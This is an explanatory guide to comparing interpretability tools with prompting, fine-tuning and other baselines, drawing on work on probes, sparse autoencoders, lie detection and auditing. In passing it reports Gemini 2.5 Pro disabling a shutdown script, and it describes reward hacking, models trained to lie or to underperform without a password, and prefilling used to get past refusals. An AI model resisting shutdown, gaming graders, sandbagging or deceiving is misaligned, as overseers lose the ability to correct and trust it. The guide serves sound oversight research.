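# How to compare interpretability methods fairly with prompting, fine-tuning and other baselines

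## The methods on each side and what a baseline is for

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, rather than only observe its outputs. Researchers first used its methods to study models, and now also use them to detect a concept in a text, change how a model answers, or find behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Other methods can often do the same jobs, some without looking inside the model. A baseline is one of these alternatives, which a tester runs on the same task as the interpretability technique. The difference between the two results shows what the technique adds.

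The models are mostly large language models, which continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Inside a language model

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that each alter them. The intermediate lists are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for lay readers, compares them to neural activity in a brain because they carry the information the model works with but are hard to decode.

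The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes its input. They are set during training and then stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations differ with every text. A gradient measures how fast some quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer, would change if a weight, an activation or part of the input were changed slightly. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can change every weight, or keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, as the common method low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does.

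Someone with black-box access to a model can send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them read or change its activations, gradients or weights, and the tools below all need some of this access.

### The interpretability tools

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for insults, a researcher collects labelled texts, records the model's activations h on each, and fits a list of numbers w so that w·h is high for insulting texts and low for the rest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows only that some direction in the activations predicts the concept, and that many equally accurate probes can pick out different directions. Determining whether the model uses any of these directions requires an intervention.

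A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, changing an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. One simple way to compute v, called difference in means, is to take the average activation on texts that show the desired trait and subtract the average on texts that do not. A researcher can also use the same vector to detect the trait by taking its dot product with new activations.

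A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, give the size of this set as 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. Training does not specify which concepts to look for, so the features have no labels at first. A person or another language model writes a label for each feature after inspecting the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable, because a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

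A language model uses a fixed matrix to convert its final layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's activations, showing which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. It needs no training data, unlike the other methods that Bhalla and colleagues compared. The tuned lens is a variant that applies a learned correction to the activations before the matrix.

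Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by how strongly the output depends on it. The simplest version multiplies each part by the gradient of the output with respect to that part. The result is often a map of highlighted words, which applies only to that input and does not show how the model behaves in general.

Two newer tools produce ordinary English. One is the activation oracle, which *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines as a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations and answer questions about them. The user inserts the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and asks, for instance, whether the sentiment is positive. The answers can be hard to judge because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, which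 a person could have read directly.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The models are trained to make the recovered activation match the original. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 equals always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. The descriptions can still contain false details, such as a specific king whom the text never mentioned. Good recovery also doesn't guarantee a useful description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system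 by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to instruct a model in a prompt. You can ask it to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or give it a text and ask whether the text mentions the bridge. Few-shot prompting adds several solved cases to the prompt before the new one. Neither method changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning on task data trains the model on the solved cases instead, so it requires either access to the weights or a provider who will do the training.

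Black-box sampling means sending a model many prompts, varying the wording, role or context, and reading its answers. One form of it, prefilling, fixes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. This can keep the model from refusing or changing the subject. A similar method fixes the start of the user's message instead. In the tests on secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues reused, the best black-box method had the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

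Simple heuristics require even less. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models, includes a bag-of-words classifier. This classifier counts how often each word occurs in a text and fits a standard statistical model to the counts, without using the language model's activations.

### Held-out accuracy, worst-group accuracy and AUROC

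Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. Testers measure it on held-out data, which are examples not used to train or adjust the classifier, because a classifier can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Suppose a classifier has to recognise requests for medical advice among 100 held-out messages, 80 in English and 20 in Spanish. If it judges 76 of the English messages and 10 of the Spanish ones correctly, its held-out accuracy is 86%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is only 50%, no better than random guessing. Testers look at the worst group when they suspect that a classifier relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data.

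Many classifiers return a score, which needs a threshold above which a case counts as positive. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) lets us compare classifiers without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three positive messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier gets only four of the six messages right.

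Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not account for how rare positive cases are, which matters to anyone who has to act on the alarms. If one message in a hundred is positive, a detector that catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 90 true alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 messages.

### What a baseline measures

A baseline estimates how well one would have done without the interpretability method. A good score alone shows only that the task can be done, perhaps by many methods.

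The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a useful example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). While working on a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this was misalignment. They first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which suggested that the model was responding to two conflicting instructions. When they reworded the prompt so that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A study of the activations might have correctly reached the same explanation, but it would have added almost nothing to what the team had learned from reading the reasoning and changing the prompt.

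The same reasoning applies to scores. In the concept-detection half of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested how well each method could pick out the texts that contain a given concept, using 500 concepts. A sparse-autoencoder feature that they selected using labelled examples reached an average AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.914 for the bag-of-words classifier. Language models wrote the test texts, and their regular habits of wording help the classifier, but on these texts the feature scored only 0.003 higher.

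A method's gain is therefore always relative to a particular baseline, and a weak baseline inflates it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regarded fair comparison with relevant baselines, on real-world tasks that were not cherry-picked, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool. They also observed that such evaluations were still relatively uncommon.

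### Which side a probe belongs to

These comparisons assume that we can tell interpretability methods from baselines, but researchers disagree about which methods count as interpretability. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the broadest definition here, that interpreting a system means explaining what it is doing in terms a human can understand. This includes "behavioral" interpretability, which studies a system entirely from the outside. Sharkey and colleagues treat probing as an established part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies internal mechanisms. They allow that reading a chain of thought could count as an interpretability technique, since it aims to explain a model's decisions, but they note that it makes no direct use of the internals.

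Wu and colleagues place probes, steering vectors and representation fine-tuning (which trains a change to the activations instead of the weights) among the methods that interpretability researchers have proposed. But in their experiments, they treat one version of representation fine-tuning as a fine-tuning baseline and another as an interpretability method. Bhalla and colleagues treat probes as interpretability methods but group steering vectors with prompting as "uninterpretable" baselines.

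Some people defend a much narrower definition, which covers only techniques that rely on a person's understanding of the model's internal computation. This excludes a probe used as a black-box classifier, because its user need not understand anything about the activations. It also excludes reading a chain of thought, because that is output rather than internal computation.

The choice can determine the winner. The table shows the average AUROCs from Wu and colleagues' concept-detection test, with the same entries sorted by three different rules.

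| What counts as interpretability | Best interpretability entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Any method that works on activations | Difference in means, 0.942 (probe, 0.940) | Prompting, 0.929 |
| As above, except classifiers fitted directly to labelled activations | SAE feature selected with labelled examples, 0.917 | Difference in means, 0.942 |
| Only methods that depend on a feature's human-readable meaning | SAE feature selected by its written label, 0.695 | Difference in means, 0.942 |

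Interpretability wins narrowly under the first rule. Prompting scored higher than the probe at two of the four layers tested, both in the larger model (0.940 to 0.933 and 0.943 to 0.942). With the same measurements, interpretability loses under the second rule and loses badly under the third.

A probe arguably counts as interpretability because it reads something no black-box user can see, and a linear probe locates a concept as a direction inside the model. But fitting a classifier to labelled examples is ordinary machine learning, whatever the examples are. A probe can also succeed while picking out a direction the model never uses, so its success is poor evidence that anyone has understood the model. The Google DeepMind team considers the label the wrong question and advises researchers to use whatever works. That advice is sensible for choosing a method, but it doesn't help someone judge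 a claim that interpretability beat its baselines.

Such a claim can mean either that access to the internals helped or that human understanding of them did. The probe counts in favour of the first claim, but for the second it is a baseline, and a hard one to beat in this test. Reporting the probe separately from both the interpretability methods and the baselines lets readers check both claims.

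## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

In 2025 Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, proposed comparisons with baselines as a way to address two worries about the insights that interpretability researchers report. An insight may be illusory, meaning that the method would have produced an equally convincing picture of a quite different model, or it may be true but unimportant.

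Marks's example of an illusion is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. On a photograph of a bird, the map highlights the silhouette, the eye and the beak. But when Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied the technique to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the maps looked just as good. The technique seems to have worked mostly as an edge detector. Marks concedes that it may still have some use, because Martin Wattenberg told him of researchers who used such maps to discover that some of their images had labels written in them.

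Researchers now know to run the random-network check, but they developed most checks of this kind only after someone had made the claims that needed them. The next new kind of claim will probably also appear before there is a check for it. Testing a method on a practical task avoids this delay. Marks reasons that if an insight is false, a method that relies on it should fail when someone tries to use it. This inference can be wrong, because a method can work well for reasons that its inventor has misunderstood.

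As an example of an unimportant insight, Marks imagines someone discovering that a rounding problem makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represent the phrase "tough luck" with numbers 1.00001 times too large. This would be true but useless. The importance of other insights is harder to judge. Neuroscientists have long hoped for a reliable truth serum, and their findings may well have brought one closer, but Marks, who says he is no expert in neuroscience, knows of nothing they have inspired that works better than alcohol. He argues that researchers who know only that they are making progress cannot tell whether they need a few more findings or a great many. Beating the best existing method, even on a toy task, is some evidence that they are close.

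### Fair fights and harder comparisons

Marks therefore asks interpretability researchers to find a downstream task on which their method beats non-interpretability baselines in a fair fight. A downstream task is one whose goal we can state without mentioning interpretability, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit behind a behaviour (the internal components that together produce it) doesn't qualify, because only an interpretability method could count as doing it. In a fair fight, the method and its baselines have the same stated affordances, which are the things each side may use, such as labelled data, access to the activations or hours of human labour.

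Marks distinguishes this level of comparison from two harder ones, and an example from his essay *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* can illustrate all three. A team is training a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest x-rays, but all its x-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all those without it come from hospital B, so the classifier can get every training image right by recognising the hospital. In a fair fight, everyone has to work with these images. An interpretability researcher might look for the features that respond to the hospital and switch them off, while a rival might crop out the parts of the image that differ between hospitals. If the researcher's classifier does better on patients from other hospitals, the model's internals have provided something the rival could not get from the same images.

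In a no-holds-barred comparison, researchers using the baseline may also change the conditions, for instance by buying x-rays of healthy patients from hospital A. A win here is stronger because it shows that the method is a good way to solve the problem even without the original restriction.

The third grade is "in the wild". Judging by its name and Marks's comments, it covers problems that have come up in practice, with whatever data, deadline and budget they have. The faulty classifier would qualify if a hospital already relied on it. The opening example of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Anthropic researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested during a pre-release audit, arguably qualifies too. A win in the wild shows that the method met a need somebody had, though a single case doesn't show how common that need is.

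For now Marks asks only for fair fights, because he thinks they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The harder grades raise the separate question of which problems will occur naturally. He accepts that anyone free to collect data that separate gender from profession would outperform his own demonstration, which removed a gender cue from a profession classifier.

A comparison that applies the same rules to every method can still favour one of them, because the researchers choose the rules. For example, banning labelled data favours a method that needs none. A win under that ban means little unless something outside the experiment would also keep people with this problem from having labels.

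Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, made a related case on the podcast AXRP (2023). He thought that interpretability work in AI safety focused too much on basic understanding, and that engineering applications would give researchers a better signal of whether the field was making progress. He still wanted some basic science alongside the applications. In 2024 he sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers of rigour.

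| Tier | What the researchers do | Casper's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Inspect some results and assert an interpretation | None |
| 2. Basic science | Draw a prediction from the interpretation, usually a simple one, and confirm it | None |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations | Do a useful kind of task in a setting that is simple, cherry-picked or convenient | Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic altered so that it kept bringing up the bridge |
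| 4. Useful engineering | Show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other techniques | Chess concepts that researchers found inside the program AlphaZero and taught to skilled players |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Show that the tool reduces risk in particular, rather than mainly advancing capabilities | None so far |

Marks considers his three grades similar but not identical to Casper's top three tiers. A demonstration can reach tier three without being compared with another method, whereas a fair fight requires that comparison even on a toy task. Casper placed the chess work only barely in tier four, based on his judgement, rather than a measured baseline, that the result might have been hard to get another way.

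### Whether a method works and whether it wins

An experiment on a downstream task can test whether a method works as intended and whether it outperforms the alternatives. Marks separated these two questions after *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* showed that deleting gendered words did about as well as his own method on the profession task.

The two questions need different comparisons. Suppose an untouched model flatters its users in 40% of conversations, a steering vector reduces this to 15%, and an instruction in the prompt reduces it to 12%. The vector has an effect, but the prompt is the better choice. Now suppose a random vector of the same strength also gives 15%. The researcher then has no reason to credit the chosen direction, and the method has not worked as intended. This would be true even if the prompt had only reached 25% and both vectors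 had beaten it. Answering both questions therefore requires the untouched model, a control that removes the supposed insight (here, the random vector), and the best alternative.

Marks thinks researchers underrate the second question. When a crude baseline matches their method, they are tempted to reply that the baseline would fail on other tasks but their method wouldn't. He is wary of this defence, even for his own work, because the method may have succeeded only by doing the same crude thing in a roundabout way. In that case, it will fail wherever the baseline does. The only way to find out is to test the method on a task where the baseline fails.

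How much a sparse autoencoder's loss should change our views depends on which method beat it. If an ordinary alternative matches or beats the autoencoder, Marks mainly concludes that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than he had thought. If the better method is arguably also an interpretability technique, such as a linear probe used to identify a misleading cue, the result mostly shifts credit from one part of the field to another. In both cases, an earlier success on the same task becomes weaker evidence for the autoencoder, because the task was easier than it looked.

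A well-run comparison can also test the wrong claim. Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind tested whether probes that read only a few sparse-autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and mostly they did not. Marks objected, in an exchange he reproduced, that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier. He thought the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Nanda answered that anyone who justifies sparse autoencoders on practical grounds should expect them to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He also took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

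It also supports Nanda's side that his team's beliefs about interpretable classifiers had led it to predict the opposite result. The failure is good evidence against using these features for that job. It is weaker evidence that the features describe the model poorly, since it was uncertain whether a good description would lead to a good classifier. Researchers can have this argument before the experiment if they write down the claim, and the result that would count against it, before they choose the task.

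### Choosing the task

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* starts from what Marks calls behavioural properties, which anyone with black-box access can establish. One example is whether a model flatters its users. It is much harder to establish this way whether a model believed a false statement when it made it. The standard machine learning method for behavioural properties is to collect suitable inputs, label or grade what the model does with them, and train it until it does well. This method is very effective, so Marks expects it to beat interpretability wherever a problem is easy to elicit and detect. He gives the example of steering with a vector computed from demonstrations of a behaviour, since one could simply train on the demonstrations.

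The concept-detection scores in the previous section partly contradict Marks's rule. Concepts in a text are easy to observe, yet difference in means narrowly beat prompting at detecting them. Marks would presumably not count this as a win for interpretability, since his definition requires human understanding of the internals. But in that case his rule holds partly because his definition is narrow. Methods can also be compared on running costs as well as accuracy. The Google DeepMind team lists cheap monitors made from probes among the benefits of working with internals, so a tester who cares about running costs could reasonably choose an easily observed behaviour.

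Some people object that they care how a network reaches its answers as well as what the answers are. Marks thinks they are confused. He offers them a choice between an AI doctor that is right 99% of the time and a fully interpretable one that is right 95% of the time, and expects most to choose the first. The choice assumes that the first doctor will be just as accurate on new patients. A classifier that recognises hospitals may also score 99% until it is used on patients from a third hospital, and looking inside it might be one way to discover the problem in time. Marks would agree about that case, because he expects interpretability to help where something obstructs the standard recipe, and he describes two such obstructions.

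One case where interpretability could help is when reviewers don't know enough to grade the behaviour. A model that writes code might be reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. If the exploit is too subtle for reviewers to notice, they will reward it. The model's activations may encode that it is exploiting the flaw, even if it won't disclose this when asked. A tool that reads this from the activations would give reviewers information they lacked.

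A test of such a tool still has to include serious questioning of the model. Marks observes that asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline in every study he knew of that classified statements as true or false. The tester also needs to know the right answer independently, because a model under pressure may produce a "false confession", a supposed secret that it does not believe.

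The other obstacle is limited data, as in the x-ray case. Marks suggests that separating the disease from the hospital might require moving sick patients between hospitals and spending a lot of money. Without new images, a classifier that recognises hospitals looks as good as one that recognises pneumonia.

The obvious reply is to get better data. Marks largely agrees, and advises people outside research to try harder on data and grading before trying interpretability. One participant in the discussion of his proposal doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. The x-ray example is open to this objection, because Hospital A presumably x-rays some people who turn out not to have pneumonia, and collecting a few hundred of their images might take less work than studying the network's features.

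The reply is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has conclusive evidence of a real chance to do harm. Its developers can invent as many such chances as they like, but if they cannot fake the evidence that would trigger the harmful behavior, more invented examples would not help. This case is hypothetical, however, and a tester who relies on a data restriction should be able to explain what removing it would take.

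Marks admits that his procedure is odd. Engineers normally start with a problem and look for the best tool, while he starts with a set of tools and looks for problems that suit them. This is a sensible way to find out whether the tools can do anything that others can't. But because the problems are chosen to suit the tools, a win shows an advantage only under the stated obstruction and doesn't show how often that obstruction occurs.

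The choice also depends on what interpretability is being used for. The Google DeepMind team concluded from its work on sparse autoencoders that they are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's thinking when no data isolate the part that matters. A benchmark that names the concept in advance and supplies labelled examples tests neither use. A test of discovery has to hide the target from both the interpretability method and the baseline, and count what each finds.

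Researchers can rarely study the future systems they worry about, so the Google DeepMind team recommends using a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. Success on the task should make the researchers believe that they have come closer to the goal. Even a good proxy can fail if people optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie would do well on a benchmark full of such reasoning, but would miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to reflect progress towards the goal, and to test on data of a different kind.

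### Whether beating baselines is the right test

Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to treating downstream scores as the standard. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether a chosen metric improved. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. Yogesh expects that once researchers use the metric to decide which projects continue, they will stop using the scoreboard for understanding. Work on internals carries extra burdens that black-box methods don't have, and only the work that beats those methods survives. The essay's example is the natural-language autoencoder. Nobody can trace its description to a particular part of the activation, and the description may be false, so it offers neither a mechanism nor a dependable monitor.

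The Google DeepMind team had already answered a version of this complaint by pointing out that a task can test understanding. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to discover it. Or a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, then make the change to test the prediction. Anthropic ran a test of this kind, in which agents predicted whether a proposed change would alter a model's behaviour. None of the three interpretability tools did better than reading the transcript alone.

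So a comparison with baselines can take understanding into account, and here the tools failed to help with a task chosen to reward it. A narrower version of Yogesh's complaint still holds, because someone can predict a model's behaviour correctly without knowing the mechanism, as the agents with only the transcript presumably did. Prediction scores are therefore not enough for a researcher who wants to know the mechanism, who also needs some other way to tell a true account from a plausible one.

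Some researchers argue that interpretability should take its standards of rigor from the natural sciences. Mainstream machine learning can get by with loose methods, they say, because public benchmarks quickly eliminate bad ideas. No benchmark measures how well people understand a network's internals, so interpretability researchers have to design their own safeguards against fooling themselves, as physicists and neuroscientists do. As a warning, they cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a 6502, a chip whose workings engineers know completely. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

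The tale supports the demand for stronger checks, though it is awkward for anyone who wants to borrow those checks from neuroscience. The known answer exposed the failure, and researchers can arrange for one in language models by training a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted property. If they train the model in a natural way, they cannot be sure what it learned, and if they force a particular solution on it, the result may not resemble anything that occurs naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* gives evidence for this concern. Activation oracles identified planted quirks at substantially different rates depending on the training method, even when the quirks were equally strong in the models' behaviour. A score on a single model organism therefore depends partly on how researchers trained it.

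Another defence of understanding is its long-run value. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares AI without theory to structural engineering without models of wind, and lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption. The list would be more persuasive if it also included fields that stayed irrelevant. Marks is more sceptical of such cases, arguing that a framework's elegance is not a strong reason to expect a use later if nobody has found one after a reasonable time.

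Potts also credits interpretability with practical improvements, such as better ways for language models to keep track of word order, which helped them handle very long texts. He counts any informal analysis as interpretability here, so these successes support careful study of models more than they support any particular tool. He is frank about interpretability's record on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing later training stages and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this required analysing circuits or activations. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

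For part of 2024, the Google DeepMind team worked without downstream tasks. It judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used. The scores improved, but nobody could explain what a given amount of remaining error implied about the tool's usefulness. The team says that it learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable, and far more once it tried them on tasks. This is one team's hindsight after a change of direction, but it illustrates a drawback that defenders of pure understanding seldom discuss. Without outside tests, researchers may take a long time to notice that their work has stalled.

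*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader standard than a benchmark score. It calls work actionable if its insights inform or guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. Orgad and colleagues rate such work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a vague hope of informing safety research to full instructions. Validation is how well they have tested that the action helps. The checklist for success includes beating standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging the model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues also want explanations to be useful to the people meant to act on them, who may be doctors or regulators as well as engineers.

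They allow that work scoring low on both scales may still be useful. For instance, early research that described parts of a language model as a store of keys and values didn't recommend any action, but later researchers drew on it to develop ways to edit individual facts in a model.

Their definition is demanding because an action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight. A tester who adopts it has to name the person who acts and establish what that person would otherwise have done, which serves as the baseline. This is hardest when the insight served only as inspiration. Orgad and colleagues list representation fine-tuning among the concrete and validated successes. Casper had heard the same example from Potts and was not persuaded, because the method drew on a general idea from interpretability rather than a specific finding about a model. An experiment showing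 that representation fine-tuning beats LoRA would not establish whether anyone would have invented it without the earlier research.

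## Writing down what each side may use

After choosing the claim and the task, the tester writes down what each method may use. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the winning method was better or just had more to work with. A table works well, with a row for each kind of resource or access and a column for each method. The tester fills it in before the experiment and corrects it afterwards.

Each cell should record both what the rules allow and what the method uses. A prompt that contains only an instruction uses no labelled examples, even when the rules allow thousands. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, but withholding the examples from a method that could have learned from them would.

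| Affordance | What to record for each method |
|---|---|
| Model access | Which operations it may perform: sampling answers, prefilling, reading output probabilities, reading or changing activations, computing gradients, updating weights |
| Data | Task labels, unlabelled text, examples that isolate the concept, and whether it may search the model's training data |
| Helper models | Which other models write prompts, generate data, label features or judge results |
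| Human labour | Hours of work, and the skills of the people who do it |
| Prior knowledge | What those people know in advance about the problem and the test |
| One-off compute | Training and preparation before the first case |
| Compute per query | Model calls and tokens for each case, including repeated samples |
| Permitted interventions | What it may change (prompt, activations, weights, training data) and which experiments it may run |

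### Model access

The usual names for levels of access are too coarse for this row. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five levels that a company might give outside auditors. Two of them, grey-box and de facto white-box access, fall between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities, while de facto white-box access lets auditors run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, including its code and training data.

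Other researchers classify the same operations differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) calls it grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access but notes that this access typically excludes the training data. If a tester writes only that both sides had white-box access, readers won't know whether either side could search the training data, so it is safer to list the operations.

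Even ordinary sampling from the model can distort a result if only one side can use it. If an investigator with an interpretability tool is also allowed to chat with the model, while the baseline works from a fixed set of answers, the chat alone might account for the whole gain.

Prefilling matters most when a model tends to refuse. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to answer multiple-choice questions from users who seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose. It often refused, so the researchers began its reply with an opening parenthesis, and it then picked an option. A method that was not allowed to prefill would have received many refusals and scored badly for a reason that has little to do with detecting lies.

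Output probabilities give more information about a model than its text does, but less than its activations do. A method that reads the final activations can compute these probabilities, so it may beat a text-only baseline only because probabilities are informative. The baseline should therefore get them too, though they don't always help much. *Did you lie?* reports that detectors using probabilities and detectors using activations both did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on truthful statements, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is the accuracy of guessing.

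A harder question is whether a baseline may use activations and gradients without interpreting them. For example, it could use gradients to search for an effective prompt, or add random noise to the activations, a technique called fuzzing. Wang and colleagues found that fuzzing generally did not make models more honest. The exception was a model they trained to solve maths problems properly only when the prompt contained a password, where fuzzing worked extremely well. If someone had steered this model with a carefully interpreted direction and compared the result only with prompting, they might have credited their interpretation with an effect that noise can also produce.

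Blind white-box methods should be treated the same way as probes. If the claim is that human understanding of the internals helps, these methods are baselines and should have the same access as the interpretability technique. If the claim is only that access to the internals helps, their success supports it, and the baseline should be the best black-box method.

Updating a model's weights can help a method whatever the training data. Three of the five models Wang and colleagues tested had learned to lie through fine-tuning, and further training on almost anything might undo this. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned the models on code, general instructions and web text. Training on honesty examples had a clearly greater effect than these controls. Without the controls, any advantage over methods that don't update weights might have come from further training alone.

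### Data

Access to task labels often determines which method does better. In Wu and colleagues' concept-detection test, the same sparse autoencoder did far better when the researchers used labelled examples to choose its feature. If the interpretability method gets labels and the prompting baseline gets only an instruction, the result reflects the value of the labels as well as the method's own contribution.

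Using labels from the test can also change what a score means. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether their methods made models state facts the models had already learned. Training on the correct answers to the test questions might have raised the score by teaching the models new facts. Wang and colleagues did not train on those answers, so more truthful responses were evidence that the models had already learned the facts.

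Unlabelled text is easy to overlook because a method often uses it indirectly, through a tool trained on it. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is trained on a large body of text that a rival method could have used for further training or to look for patterns. Data that isolate the concept are even more valuable. In the x-ray example, whichever side had a few hundred images of healthy patients from hospital A would probably win.

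The tester should also record how closely the permitted data resemble the test. Half of Wang and colleagues' honesty examples showed a model confessing to harmful instructions in its system prompt, and they acknowledge that these examples resemble one of their five tests. If only one method had trained on them, part of its advantage on that test would have come from having seen similar examples.

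The comparison should also state whether each side may search the model's training data, because developers can grant that access separately from access to the weights. Such a search can make an investigation trivial if the data describe the behaviour investigators are looking for.

### Helper models, labour and prior knowledge

A strong helper model can account for most of a method's performance, so if only one side may consult it, the comparison mostly measures the size of the helper. Anthropic researchers fine-tuned open models to judge whether their own statements were lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies the models had trained on, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Asking a larger model, with no examples, often worked better than the fine-tuned detectors.

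Interpretability methods also have helpers that testers may forget to list, such as the language model that labelled an autoencoder's features. A helper can also change how useful a black-box permission is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, that prefilling became much more useful once an auxiliary model wrote varied prompts for it. They call such support scaffolding. Recording only "prefilling: allowed" for both sides would hide whether each side had it.

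Human labour can partly substitute for data. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours reading feature labels to find the features that respond to which hospital took a chest x-ray. In the same time, a colleague working on the baseline might label 2,000 images or find out which parts of the image to crop. If the baseline gets only one hour, the ledger should show this, because the interpretability method's gain may come from the nine extra hours of work.

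Testers are most likely to leave the prior knowledge row blank. Wang and colleagues tuned their lie detectors to work across all five tests, without adapting them to any particular one. They also report a detector that broke this rule. It used a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for the correct multiple-choice answer, and it was perfectly accurate on the questions with harmful intent.

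Only someone who knew that the lies would be wrong answers to multiple-choice questions would have picked that feature, so the result is a weaker success for interpretability than it looks. A person using prompts could use the same knowledge by removing the harmful context and asking again. In the main version of the test, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, this should recover nearly all the right answers, because the researchers kept only questions that this model answered correctly when asked neutrally. The fair comparison is therefore between the feature and the neutral question, since a general-purpose detector would not be chosen with the same knowledge of the test.

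Sometimes a method relies on knowing that there is something to find. For example, someone who prompts a model to complete the words "The secret is" already assumes that it has a secret. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their models to build their auditing tools, so the tools were partly tuned to the kinds of behaviour in the benchmark. Developers of any rival tool should have the same 12 models for development.

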